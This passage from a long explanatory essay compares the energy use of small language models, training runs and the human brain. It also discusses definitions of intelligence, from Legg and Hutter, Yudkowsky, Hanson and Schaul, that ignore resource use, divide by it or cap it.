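| Qwen2.5 7B | 119 W | 821 J | 2.48 J |
| Qwen3.5 4B, thinking off | 114 W | 879 J | 1.87 J |
| Qwen3.5 4B, thinking on | 124 W | 3,590 J | 1.94 J |

The figures cover only the graphics card, so the whole computer might draw more than 150 W. Zähl and colleagues did not test a 12B model. Since power rose only slightly between the 4B and 7B models, a 12B model would probably draw only a little more and take longer to reply.

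The last two rows show how a "thinking" mode, in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, affects energy use. Each token took about the same energy, but the model produced many more of them, so the average prompt used four times as much. All the Gemma scores in the first table are for thinking mode, so some of their accuracy comes from using more time and energy on each answer, which a limit on memory does not prevent.

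Even less power is enough if the user can wait. In *Benchmarking Local Language Models for Social Robots using Edge Devices* (2026), a Raspberry Pi 4, a computer the size of a credit card, ran a 7-billion-parameter model at 2.5 tokens a second and 0.90 tokens per joule. Those figures imply a power draw of about 2.8 W. A 100-token reply would take 40 seconds and use about 111 joules.

### How developers make small models capable

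Part of the answer is distillation, which means training a small model, the student, on the outputs of a large one, the teacher. In ordinary training, a model reads a text and learns to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. After "The capital of Australia is", the text might supply only "Canberra". A teacher supplies a probability for many possible continuations, perhaps 90% for "Canberra", 5% for "located" and 2% for "the". The student therefore learns more from each example. Training reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities, which a developer can measure as

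difference = Σ p(w) × log [p(w) / q(w)]

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over the possible tokens. The result is zero when the two agree exactly.

Meta used this method to train Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters designed for personal computers with 32 GB of memory. According to *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the teacher was Muse Spark, one of Meta's most capable models. For the first 95% of the main training stage, Muse Glimmer learned to match the probabilities that Muse Spark gave to its 256 most likely tokens, and for the last 5% it learned from the actual text. At a later stage, Muse Glimmer wrote its own answers and was trained on Muse Spark's probabilities for each token, which taught it to recover from its own mistakes.

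Quantization reduces memory by storing each parameter with fewer bits:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Gemma 4 12B has about 11.9 billion parameters, which take up 24 GB at 16 bits each and would take up 6 GB at 4 bits each. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the computer divides the parameters into small blocks and stores a scale for each block. If a block's scale is 0.1, for example, the computer stores a parameter of 0.43 as 4 and reads it back as 0.4. The scales take up some space, which is one reason the compressed model needs 7.65 GB instead of 6 GB. Google's developers reduced the damage from rounding by simulating the rounding during training, so the parameters could adjust to it.

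Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that reducing a model's precision from 16 bits to 4 cut energy use by a factor of 3 to 3.5. Accuracy fell by about 2.5 percentage points each time they halved the number of bits. They recommend a large model at 4 bits over a small one at 16. Their example only weakly supports this, at least where memory is the limit. On a test of graduate-level knowledge, Qwen3-14B at 4 bits scored 49.0% and Qwen3-4B at 16 bits scored 48.5%. The two need similar amounts of memory, about 7 GB and 8 GB, and a half-point gap on 10,000 questions is too small to show which is better.

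Developers also train small models for much longer than they would if they only wanted the best model for a fixed amount of training computation. A common rule of thumb puts that optimum at about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Meta's design for Muse Glimmer used about 550 tokens per parameter, or 16.5 trillion in total. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3 × 10^24 operations. By the rule of thumb, Meta should have used that computation to train a model with about 160 billion parameters. Such a model would need 80 GB even at 4 bits per parameter, so Meta accepted less efficient training to get a model that people could run at home.

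### Counting the training

The desktop computer's electricity use does not include the electricity used for all this preparation. Google trained Gemma 4 12B on 12,288 chips at once. Even if each chip drew only 150 watts, together they would have drawn 1.8 megawatts, about ten times Watson's maximum power.

The energy that training adds to each answer depends on how many answers the model gives. At the peak efficiency of Nvidia's H100 chip, 3 × 10^24 operations take about 590,000 kWh. Muse Glimmer also depended on the larger Muse Spark. Meta's description of Muse Glimmer doesn't include a training total for Muse Spark, so the table uses Ostrovsky's figure of 10^26 operations for a recent leading model and divides the energy by different numbers of answers.

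| Replies over the model's lifetime | Muse Glimmer's training, per reply | With the teacher's training added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2,100 J | 74,000 J |
| 100 billion | 21 J | 740 J |
| 10 trillion | 0.2 J | 7 J |

These are low estimates because chips in use run below their peak efficiency. For comparison, Qwen2.5 7B used 821 joules per prompt. If people ask Muse Glimmer only a billion questions, its own training adds more than twice that much energy to each reply, but at 100 billion questions it adds very little.

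The last column is harder to interpret because only part of Muse Spark's training should count toward Muse Glimmer. Muse Glimmer learned mostly by imitating Muse Spark, but Meta also built Muse Spark for other purposes.

### What the limits achieved

The commenters who told p4wnc6 to build a prototype first and optimise it later were largely right about the order of the work. Meta built a large model, used it to train a smaller one, and then compressed the smaller model.

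p4wnc6 was right about something else. Nobody got these models by shrinking Watson, and they do answer questions more economically. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so an average reply from Qwen2.5 7B, about 330 tokens, takes roughly 4.6 trillion. Watson's cluster could perform about 240 trillion in the three seconds it had for a clue. The comparison is rough because Watson may not have used its full capacity, but a fiftyfold difference leaves a good deal of room for error. Answering on a small computer did take a more economical program, as p4wnc6 expected. Developers obtained it through an enormous amount of training.

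Memory limits have also led to some better designs. In the 12B model, the Gemma team replaced a 550-million-parameter image-processing component with a 35-million-parameter one. The team also found a way for some of its models to store up to 37.5% less data about a long text as they process it. Such savings are useful on large computers too, which supports p4wnc6's belief that solutions to tightly limited problems carry over to others.

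A limit can also favour a design that is not better in general. Many large models, including gpt-oss-120b, are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. This saves computation but not memory. Meta's developers found that, with memory fixed at 32 GB, a model that uses all its parameters for every token used training computation 2 to 2.5 times more efficiently than a mixture of experts. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that mixtures of experts gave the best accuracy per watt on machines with plenty of memory. Researchers who limit memory will therefore favour a different design from those who limit power.

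Resource limits can lead to better methods, but they reward anything that saves the limited resource, including leaving out unpopular Wikipedia pages and storing ready-made answers. When a limit applies only to running the model, developers can also meet it by moving computation into training. Testing whether a method learns and represents knowledge as efficiently as people do would therefore also require limiting the computation used for training, including the training of any teacher model.

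## Comparing machines with the human brain's twenty watts

A Raspberry Pi running a small language model draws less power than a human brain. The chips that trained Gemma 4 12B together drew about 90,000 times as much as a brain, even if each used only 150 watts. People cite both kinds of figure when they compare machines with minds, and nearly always put the brain at 20 watts.

### Where the figure comes from

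Researchers derive the number from diet and oxygen use. Hypertextbook's *Power of a Human Brain* collects several versions of the calculation. An adult who eats 2,400 kilocalories a day uses energy at an average rate of

2,400 × 4,184 J / 86,400 s ≈ 116 W

The brain uses about 20% of the body's roughly 115 W, or 23 W. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* puts the brain's needs at about 400 kilocalories a day, or 19 W. The 150 W that p4wnc6 allowed for a person in the argument over Watson is therefore generous as an average over day and night.

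The brain uses a larger share of the body's energy in childhood. According to *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks*, a newborn's brain uses about 120 kilocalories a day, which is only 6 W but 75% of the baby's energy intake.

### What the brain spends it on

Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) describes a review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues, who found that the brain uses only about 5% more energy on demanding tasks than at rest, or about 1 W for a brain that runs on 20 W. The resting brain regulates the body and, some neuroscientists think, predicts what will happen next. A machine that only answers questions has no body to regulate, so counting all 20 W toward a person's answer overstates the power used to produce it.

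Most of the energy goes to sending signals. In *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, Levy and Calvert (2021) count a neuron as computing when it combines its inputs into an estimate of something, such as whether a horizontal bar is in view, and as communicating when it carries the result elsewhere unchanged. An earlier version of the paper, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, puts computation in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, at 0.1 W and long-distance communication at 3.5 W. These figures add up to much less than 20 W because they cover only the cortex, and only energy that cells have already converted into ATP, the molecule that powers them.

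The ratio depends on what counts as computation. Levy and Calvert's first draft, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), put computation at 0.2 W and the ratio at about 20. *Brain power*, a commentary on the published paper, reports their estimate that 27% of the cortex's energy goes to growing synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain thus spends part of its 20 W on learning, whereas a language model in use has normally finished training.

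In computer chips, too, communication can take far more energy than computation. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites about 20 femtojoules for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, roughly 64,000 times as much.

The brain saves energy by working slowly. Quanta Magazine reports that neurons would transmit the most information if they fired about 250 times a second, but on average they fire about 4 times. The neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey explains that evolution favoured information per unit of energy, and that the best rate on this measure is below 10 times a second. A comparison in watts therefore judges machines on their use of energy, which the brain evolved to save and machine designers could buy more of.

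### Landauer's limit

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information. If a device resets a bit to zero whatever its previous value, it must release at least

E = kT ln 2

as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. This is Landauer's limit. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, it is about 3 × 10^-21 J, so 20 W could pay for nearly 7 × 10^21 erasures a second.

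Estimates of how close the brain comes to this limit differ. *Brain activity and cognition* cites measurements on blowflies, whose visual system uses about 5 × 10^-14 J per bit of information, some 17 million times the limit. Levy and Calvert estimate that a neuron computes 10^8 times fewer bits per joule than the ideal.

Jacob Cannell reached a very different conclusion on LessWrong in 2022. He argued that the brain is within a factor of about ten of the practical limit for a machine of its kind. His case begins with errors. If energy E separates the two states of a bit, heat will flip it by accident with probability of about

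e^(−E/kT)

At Landauer's minimum energy, the probability of error is one half, which makes the bit useless. Reducing errors to one in a trillion requires about 40 times that energy.

Cannell then estimated the least energy needed for the brain's two main physical tasks:

- **Signals along the wiring.** The brain has about 10^9 metres of nerve fibre, or 10^18 nanometres. He assumed that moving a bit one nanometre costs 10^-19 J and that each fibre carries about 10 bits a second. Multiplying the three gives 1 W.
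- **Operations at the synapses.** He treated each synaptic event as a multiplication with 8-bit precision. An analog device needs about 2^16, or 65,000, charged particles to represent a number that precisely, at a cost of about 10^-15 J. At 10^14 to 10^15 operations a second, this comes to between 0.1 and 1 W.

The total is 1 to 2 W, against an actual 10 to 20 W.

This does not contradict the factor of 10^8, because Cannell took much of the brain's way of working as given. He asked how little energy any hardware could use to send the same signals over the same distances and multiply with the same precision, whereas Levy and Calvert compared the information a neuron produces with the most that the same energy could produce in principle. One commenter rightly objected that Cannell had not shown how much of the brain's computation is needed for thinking, since a machine might reach the same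 conclusions with fewer signals.

Cannell's estimate also depends heavily on how precise he assumes synapses are. He cites measurements that put the average synapse at about 5 bits. At 5 bits instead of 8, the number of particles falls to about 1,000, and the minimum energy per operation falls 64-fold. He anticipated this objection and argued that the most precise synapses account for most of the energy, which is true if enough of them reach 8 bits.

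Another commenter compared the wiring figure with an ordinary network cable, which sends 10 billion bits a second each way over 100 metres and uses 2 to 5 W at each end. That is 2 to 5 × 10^-21 J per bit per nanometre, 20 to 50 times less than Cannell's main figure. A cable is far thicker than a nerve fibre, and millions of them would not fit in a skull, so the comparison does not show whether the brain could do better at its size. A data centre has more room for such cables.

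Another objection is that Cannell's limit applies to conventional chips and is not a law of nature. A device needs a high energy barrier to keep a bit stable, but in principle it can recover most of that energy afterwards instead of releasing it as heat. Cannell excluded such reversible machines as too exotic for the near future.

### If chips are nearly as efficient as they can be

Cannell applied the same reasoning to graphics processors and concluded that those of 2021 were already within a factor of 10 to 100 of their limits. If that is right, the objection that efficiency can come later holds only for a limited time. At Epoch AI's rate of 40% a year, hardware efficiency improves by a factor of 10 in about seven years and a factor of 100 in about fourteen. Once hardware reaches its limits, developers would need a different kind of chip or a better program to save more energy. This would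 partly support p4wnc6's argument from the physical limits of computing, although p4wnc6 made it too early for it to be right about Watson.

Cannell expected the new kind of chip to resemble the brain. A synapse stores the strength of a connection and multiplies by it in the same place. A graphics processor keeps the strengths in separate memory and has to fetch them. He calculated that for a network the size of the brain, moving 10^15 bits about 3 centimetres takes 3,000 J, so doing this 100 times a second would take 300 kW. The brain sends only the neurons' outputs over long distances, so it moves about 10,000 times fewer numbers that far.

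A conventional machine can save much of the energy it uses to fetch numbers from memory by using each number for many copies of the network at once. Cannell imagined about 1,000 graphics processors that together have enough memory for one brain-sized network and can run about 1,000 copies of it at human speed. They would draw a megawatt, or 1 kW per copy.

He concluded from this that AGI would arrive only when chips had little room left to improve, so its abilities would grow more slowly afterwards. He also concluded that it would have to be something like a brain, trained and educated as people are.

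The commenters found several gaps in that inference. Two very different designs can both be close to the limit. Putting memory beside the arithmetic circuits changes the chip in a way a programmer might hardly notice, so it doesn't necessarily make the machine think like a person.

The brain's slowness also rules out methods a computer can use. Each step of neural processing takes about 10 milliseconds, so a brain that recognises an object in a tenth of a second can take only about ten steps in sequence. One commenter compared this with calculating a sine. A programmer allowed only two clock cycles has to store a giant table of answers, but one allowed two hundred can compute the value with almost no memory. The brain may similarly use a huge amount of memory because it has so little time, and a machine that can take a million steps in sequence might need much less memory.

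Later models partly support this objection. Cannell expected language models to need slightly more than 10^14 parameters to perform at roughly human level on benchmarks. Gemma 4 12B, which has about 10^10, scores 78.8% on graduate-level science questions. It doesn't match people at everything, but for this kind of test the estimate was thousands of times too high. Still, the successful models are neural networks that learn from examples, as he predicted, so the resemblance to the brain holds at that general level.

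### What a kilowatt costs

The most persistent critic in the thread accepted nearly all of Cannell's physics but denied that it mattered. This commenter defined AGI as software that does all important intellectual tasks as well as the brain does, whatever the cost, and argued that a machine ten thousand times less efficient than a brilliant mathematician would still change the world if it were more capable and faster. A company can buy more electricity, so its machines don't have to work within the brain's tiny energy budget.

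The two agreed on the main calculations. Cannell put the power and cooling for a 1 kW agent at about $2,000 a year. The agent would use 8,760 kWh a year, so this implies a high price of 23 cents per kWh. Elsewhere in the discussion he priced 100 megawatts at $5,000 an hour, or 5 cents per kWh. At that rate the agent's electricity would cost $438 a year. He estimated that renting the hardware would cost $5,000 a year from the cheapest supplier and at least $20,000 at commercial rates, so energy would be between 2% and 40% of the bill.

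The same prices show where power use would become a barrier.

| Power relative to the brain | Power | Electricity per year at 5 cents | At 23 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 1 kW | $438 | $2,000 |
| 1,000 times | 20 kW | $8,800 | $40,000 |
| 10,000 times | 200 kW | $88,000 | $400,000 |
| 1,000,000 times | 20 MW | $8.8 million | $40 million |

A machine that used a thousand times the brain's power could still pay for itself if it did a skilled worker's job. At ten thousand times, it would be hard for the machine to cover its cost, as Cannell said, unless it worked much faster or better than a person. So the critic is right that energy isn't the main obstacle for the first such machine. Cannell himself said the obstacle was knowledge.

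Energy matters more to how many machines can run. Epoch AI put the capacity of the world's AI data centres at 30 gigawatts in late 2025, enough to run 30 million agents at 1 kW each. Cannell thought the world could support billions of agents without dramatically increasing its power production. Even one billion would need 1,000 gigawatts, more than thirty times the capacity of those data centres.

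### How much computation would match the brain?

In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how many operations a second a computer would need to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, and unlikely that it would take more than 10^21. The number needed doesn't depend on the brain's power, though one can convert it into watts by choosing a chip.

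Popular comparisons often treat the two questions as one. IFLScience's *The human brain runs on 20 watts of power* quotes Advait Madhavan of NIST, the US standards agency, who equated the brain with a computer doing 10^18 operations a second. *You're a Dim Bulb* (Zimmer, 2006) reports Stanford engineer Kwabena Boahen's claim that the brain does 10^16 "calculations" a second on 10 W and that an equally powerful computer would need a gigawatt. The table shows how much power a computer would need to match each estimate at the peak efficiency of Nvidia's H100 chip, 1.4 trillion operations per second per watt.

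| Estimate for the brain | Operations per second | Power with H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 10^14 | 71 W |
| Carlsmith | 10^15 | 710 W |
| Boahen | 10^16 | 7.1 kW |
| Madhavan | 10^18 | 710 kW |

Boahen's figure of a gigawatt has fallen to about 7 kW, with no change in the estimate of what the brain does. Estimates still differ by a factor of 10,000, mostly because they count different things in the brain as operations. A claim that computers are thousands of times less efficient than the brain has to be based on one of these rows or on a comparison of particular tasks.

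### Twenty years of food

Sam Altman compared tasks when he spoke about the energy it takes to train a human in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. Outlook Business' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Rebuts ChatGPT Energy-Guzzle Claims* reports that he included the evolution of the "hundred billion people that have ever lived", who learned to avoid predators and do science. He also accepted that AI's total energy use is a fair concern, and said the world should move quickly to nuclear, wind and solar power.

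MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026) reports criticism from industry leaders and sustainability advocates. Much of the public reaction was moral. The Poke's *Uber tech bro Sam Altman said humans consumed so much more energy* (2026) collects posts, including one by L. David Fairchild, who accused Altman of treating humans as "inefficient meat computers" that need years of food before they become useful. Spider's Web's *Szef OpenAI dojeżdża sceptyków. "Musisz jeść 20 lat, nim będziesz mądry"* (2026) reports a more practical objection, that the energy human development used in the past does not justify straining the energy system further now. Complex's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Defends AI’s Energy Costs* points out that Altman gave no source for his claim that AI had probably caught up.

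A 150 W body uses 26 megawatt-hours (MWh) in twenty years, of which a 20 W brain uses about 3.5 MWh. Both figures are rough because children use energy differently from adults. Their bodies are smaller, but a young child's brain can take up to half of the body's basic energy needs (Jamadar, 2025).

Developers seldom publish the energy used in training, so it has to be estimated from the number of operations. Ostrovsky's figure for a recent leading model, 10^26 operations, would take about 20,000 MWh at the H100's peak efficiency. That is as much energy as 5,700 brains, or 750 whole people, use while growing up. The true figure is probably several times higher, because this estimate assumes peak efficiency.

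Whether this is a lot of energy depends on how many copies of the model do useful work. If 750 copies each did one person's job for a whole career, training would use no more energy per worker than raising a person does. If the company trained a new model every year for forty years, it would need 30,000 copies to match that figure. With a million copies, each one's share of a single training run would be 20 kWh, less than a person uses in a week.

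### What to charge to a person's answer

Altman's comparison of a trained model with a person answering the same question does not specify which of the person's energy use to count. The table spreads each amount of energy over a working life of forty years, with 220 eight-hour days a year. The last column shows how long the person would take to use 0.31 Wh, Lavista Ferres's median for a query to a large AI service.

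| What is counted | Power per working hour | Time to use 0.31 Wh |
|---|---|---|
| Extra brain activity from concentrating | 1 W | 19 minutes |
| The whole brain | 20 W | 56 seconds |
| The whole body | 150 W | 7 seconds |
| The body, with nights and days off in those forty years | 750 W | 1.5 seconds |
| All of that and the first twenty years | 1,120 W | 1 second |

If a person would take two minutes to write a reply, the machine uses less energy on every count except the first. So Altman's claim is plausible for ordinary written questions, provided the model's answer is as good as the person's. It is less certain for questions a person can answer in a few seconds, or for tasks where the model produces a lot of intermediate reasoning.

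The critics' moral point affects which row to use. People do not eat for twenty years in order to answer questions, and they will keep eating if a machine answers instead. For someone deciding whether to build another data centre, having a person answer therefore adds about 1 W, and the machine saves energy only on questions that would take a person more than 19 minutes. The last row suits other purposes, such as estimating how much energy a society needs to have skilled workers at all. By that measure, a person needs about as much power as one of Cannell's 1 kW agents, excluding the energy used to train the agent.

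### Evolution and culture

If each of the hundred billion ancestors Altman cites lived thirty years at 100 W, together they used about 2.6 trillion MWh. Divided among the roughly eight billion people alive today, that adds about 330 MWh each, more than twelve times the energy for twenty years of food.

The energy used by evolution is irrelevant to how much energy the next answer takes, because nobody has to repeat evolution. A full history of how each ability came about would include evolution for both humans and machines. It would also include culture for both, since language models learn from many of the same books as students.

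A comparison of how well humans and machines learn should count evolution mainly on the human side. A baby is born with a brain shaped by natural selection, while a network usually starts training with random parameters. It would be unfair to compare a child's few years of learning with all of a model's training and conclude that the child simply has a better method.

Energy is a poor measure of learning because it depends so heavily on hardware. The amount of experience needed is more informative. Cannell estimated that a person taking in five words a second for 64 years would take in about 10 billion words. Meta's Muse Glimmer trained on 16.5 trillion tokens, over a thousand times as many. People also learn by seeing and doing, which may make up for part of the gap. This difference doesn't depend on the price of electricity, and even the critic who dismissed energy efficiency thought that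 efficiency with data might matter.

### What the brain's wattage can establish

The brain shows that a physical system can have general intelligence on 20 W, so human-level thought does not inherently need megawatts. This gives engineers a good reason to look for more energy-efficient designs, and it supports p4wnc6's proposal as a long-term research target.

However, the proof applies to brains, and no one knows whether a silicon chip can do the same on 20 W. A machine that draws more power than the brain doesn't necessarily run a cruder program. At the H100's efficiency, a program doing Carlsmith's 10^15 operations a second would draw 35 times as much power as the brain even if it followed the brain's procedure exactly.

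## Definitions of intelligence with and without a resource term

The way a definition of intelligence treats resource use can change which machine ranks first. The brain's power consumption of 20 watts, for example, is relevant to how intelligent people are only if the definition includes resource use. Some definitions leave it out, some divide performance by it, and some set a resource limit in advance. Others treat a shortage of resources as the reason intelligence exists.

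### A score that ignores cost

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, wrote the best-known formal definition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

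- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
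- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for more. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one millionth. Legg and Hutter use this weighting to build in Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. An agent that favoured needlessly complicated explanations like this one would do badly in simple environments and get a low score.

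Deep Blue would also score very low, because it can only play chess. Its ability to examine 200 million positions a second makes no difference to its score. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that records what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten the program repeats the action that has brought the most reward, and otherwise it acts at random. It learns something in almost any environment. The ranking agrees with McDermott's view that Deep Blue's real weakness was its narrowness.

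The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI chooses each action in four steps:

1. It considers every computable environment that is consistent with its observations so far.
2. It gives simpler environments more weight. If two explanations fit equally well and one is three bits shorter, the shorter one is eight times as probable.
3. It works out every way the future might go after each possible action.
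4. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity, K, of every environment. Even if one could, there would be far too many possible futures to evaluate. The agent at the top of the scale therefore needs unlimited computation.

The formula also has problems unrelated to resource use. K depends partly on the programming language used to describe the environments, and Legg and Hutter concede that a different choice can change how agents rank. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. Legg and Hutter also don't know how well a person would score, so the formula can't be used to decide whether a person or a machine is more intelligent. They think some learning programs might score higher because the human brain is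 specialised for human senses.

### Why Legg and Hutter left efficiency out

Legg and Hutter considered several definitions of intelligence that mention limited resources, including Kurzweil's, and judged this condition "either superfluous, or wrong". If resource limits are unavoidable, every agent already works within them and the definition need not mention them. If they are avoidable, someone might one day discover a vastly more powerful kind of computing, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent.

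They also imagine a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a person. Its smaller brain would not lead anyone to call it more intelligent than a human. They apply the same reasoning to Block's table of replies. If a machine performs well in a wide range of environments, they do not care whether it uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table.

The claim that a resource limit is superfluous fits Legg and Hutter's informal definition better than their formula. An agent that takes a century to choose an action fails at most goals in the real world, but in the formula the environment doesn't change until the agent acts. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, point out that two agents that act identically get the same score even if one needs infinitely more computation. The formula would need an additional term for the score to reflect slowness.

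The example of a rat as intelligent as a human is a good argument against dividing ability by brain size, but it doesn't rule out every comparison of efficiency. One can say that the two are equally intelligent and that the rat's brain is better designed. Legg and Hutter accept something close to this. They reject efficiency as part of the definition of intelligence, but they call getting the most intelligence from each unit of computation a key goal of AI.

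Efficient use of data does raise an agent's score under their formula, because an agent that learns from few observations starts collecting rewards sooner. The AI researcher François Chollet later defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills.

To turn the definition into a usable test, Legg and Hutter also suggest replacing K with a measure that combines the length of an environment's program with its running time. This measure counts the time needed to simulate the problem but does not limit how long the agent can take to solve it.

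### Dividing achievement by resources

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI theory, proposed that intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization". He measured optimization by how rare a result is among all the possible results:

bits of optimization = log₂(possible outcomes / outcomes at least as good)

Yudkowsky suggested measuring an agent's efficiency by dividing its optimization power, in bits, by the resources it uses. If only one in 1,024 possible wing designs works at least as well as the one an engineer chose, the engineer has achieved 10 bits of optimization. An agent has to optimize in many kinds of problem to count as cross-domain.

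A commenter questioned the measure of achievement itself, before it is divided by resources. If a program must output 10 million identical bits, only two strings qualify, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits. A pleasant song of the same length is worth fewer bits because far more strings qualify, although writing one seems much harder. In the comments on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because a person sees at once that a short program will solve it. Someone trying strings at random would find it harder than the song.

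That is a fair defence of measuring rarity, but it makes dividing by resources look worse. Printing 10 million identical bits takes about one operation per bit of optimization. The mind in Yudkowsky's own example uses a trillion operations to achieve 40 bits, or 25 billion operations per bit, so the printing program is about 25 billion times as efficient by this measure. The cross-domain requirement excludes the program because it can do nothing else, but a device with even a little breadth could score well for the same reason.

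The invented scores below show how this could happen on an ordinary test with four choices per question.

| System | Score out of 100 | Power | Points per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip that always answers "A" | 25 | 0.001 W | 25,000 |
| Model on a phone | 60 | 5 W | 12 |
| Person (brain only) | 90 | 20 W | 4.5 |
| Large model | 95 | 1,000 W | 0.095 |

The chip scores about 2,000 times as high per watt as the phone. An examiner could subtract the 25 points that guessing earns, which would reduce the chip's score to zero. But if the chip stored enough answers to gain one more point, it would score 1,000 points per watt and still rank first.

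Another commenter compared a supercomputer that thinks at a third-grade level with a phone that thinks at a second-grade level on a thousandth of the resources. If we use the grades as scores, the phone's ratio of score to resources is about 667 times as high. The commenter said people would still call the supercomputer more intelligent, because in ordinary English intelligence means mental power, not efficiency.

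That seems right. A parent choosing a tutor for a third-grader would want the supercomputer, and its electricity bill would be a separate consideration.

### Hanson's production function

The economist Robin Hanson objected that dividing by resources "makes little sense". He suggested a production function, which economists use to relate what a factory or a worker produces to everything that goes into the work. For a thinking machine it might look like this:

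output = f(computation, memory, time, knowledge, design)

One can then ask how much the output rises when one input increases and the others stay fixed. Suppose doubling a program's memory raises its test score from 60 to 62, while doubling its computation raises it from 60 to 75. The program gains much more from extra computation than from extra memory, which a single ratio would hide. Hanson admitted that it is hard to group so many different tasks and inputs, and to decide which inputs or features count as intelligence.

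Yudkowsky used two hypothetical minds to show why dividing optimization by computation is crude. Suppose one achieves 40 bits of optimization with a trillion operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Their ratios are equal, but he thought the second mind was probably better designed, because each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are good enough. A blind search would need about a trillion (2^40) times as many attempts to reach 80 bits as to reach 40, while the second mind needed only twice the computation.

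Yudkowsky also doubted that the production function would solve the problem. Economists can use market prices to compare inputs, but somebody has to set the prices, and a more powerful mind might value the same inputs differently. If a mind prefers extra memory to extra processing time, an observer can't tell whether memory is more valuable or the mind uses its processors badly. Ideas are also harder to add up than manufactured goods, because a second copy of a file is worth almost nothing.

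He thought he might have to settle for comparing minds at equal resources. This gives only a partial ordering, because two minds cannot be ranked if one performs better but uses more resources. That rules out ranking the phone against the supercomputer, or Watson against Ken Jennings, since Watson won but drew far more power.

A partial ordering often leaves two systems unranked, but it doesn't rank the trivial chip first. It also gives the two sides less to disagree about, because someone who thinks only results matter can accept it as a ranking of designs while still denying that a better design means more intelligence.

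Nobody can apply Yudkowsky's measure exactly because, as he admitted, optimization power cannot be calculated for any real-world problem. There are too many possible outcomes to count, though he thought approximate methods were possible.

### Capping the resources

IQ tests avoid the need for a ratio by giving everyone the same time and forbidding calculators. Schaul and colleagues recommend a similar approach for machines. They distinguish between giving an agent a limited budget and weighting its performance by the resources it consumes, and they cite a definition by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as an example of weighting.

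They call weighting by speed "seriously flawed" because it rewards agents they describe as hyperactive, which act randomly and extremely fast. Suppose a careful program takes a second to play a game and wins 90% of the time, while a random one takes a microsecond and wins 1% of the time. The random program wins 10,000 games per second, compared with 0.9 for the careful one.

Their own test gives the agent a fixed amount of time in each game and works as follows:

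1. The agent begins with a learning phase, in which its rewards do not count.
2. It decides when to switch to the evaluation phase and cannot switch back. The game then starts again from the beginning.
3. Its score is the average reward over the games it completes before time runs out.
4. An agent that never switches scores zero.

The average removes the advantage of playing badly at high speed. The learning phase lets an agent experiment without penalty, and very different programs can take the same test. One might spend its time reasoning about the rules, while another might try thousands of strategies and keep the best.

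Schaul and colleagues suggest measuring time in processor instructions, so that results depend as little as possible on the hardware. This fits the earlier argument for judging programs by operations instead of watts. Schaul and colleagues also prefer games that continue while the agent thinks. A slow agent then loses opportunities, and how much it loses depends on the game. A delay might lose a fast game but would hardly matter in correspondence chess.

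A judge still has to choose the budget. Suppose program A scores 60 after a minute and 62 after an hour, while program B scores 20 after a minute and 95 after an hour. Which program ranks higher depends on the budget. Schaul and colleagues propose using several budgets, with half the trials at the shortest, a quarter at twice that length, and so on. This gives short budgets the most weight, so it would favour A unless the shortest budget was already long.

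The budget must also cover the right resource, since Block's lookup table would do well under a limit on time alone. Schaul and colleagues considered only time, though they thought most of their arguments applied to other resources. They offered their test as a sketch of how to measure general intelligence.

### The best program for a given machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Devika Subramanian of Cornell asked what would count as perfect behaviour for a machine with limited resources. They objected to the traditional ideal of perfect rationality, in which an agent always takes the action with the highest expected value given what it knows. Working out that action takes time, so no real agent can meet the standard except in trivial environments.

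AI researchers often settled for programs that would eventually find the right action. Russell and Subramanian's example is a chess program that chooses the right move but takes 10^50 times too long. One could instead require an agent to do the most useful calculations in the time available. But choosing those calculations also takes time, and can be harder than the original problem.

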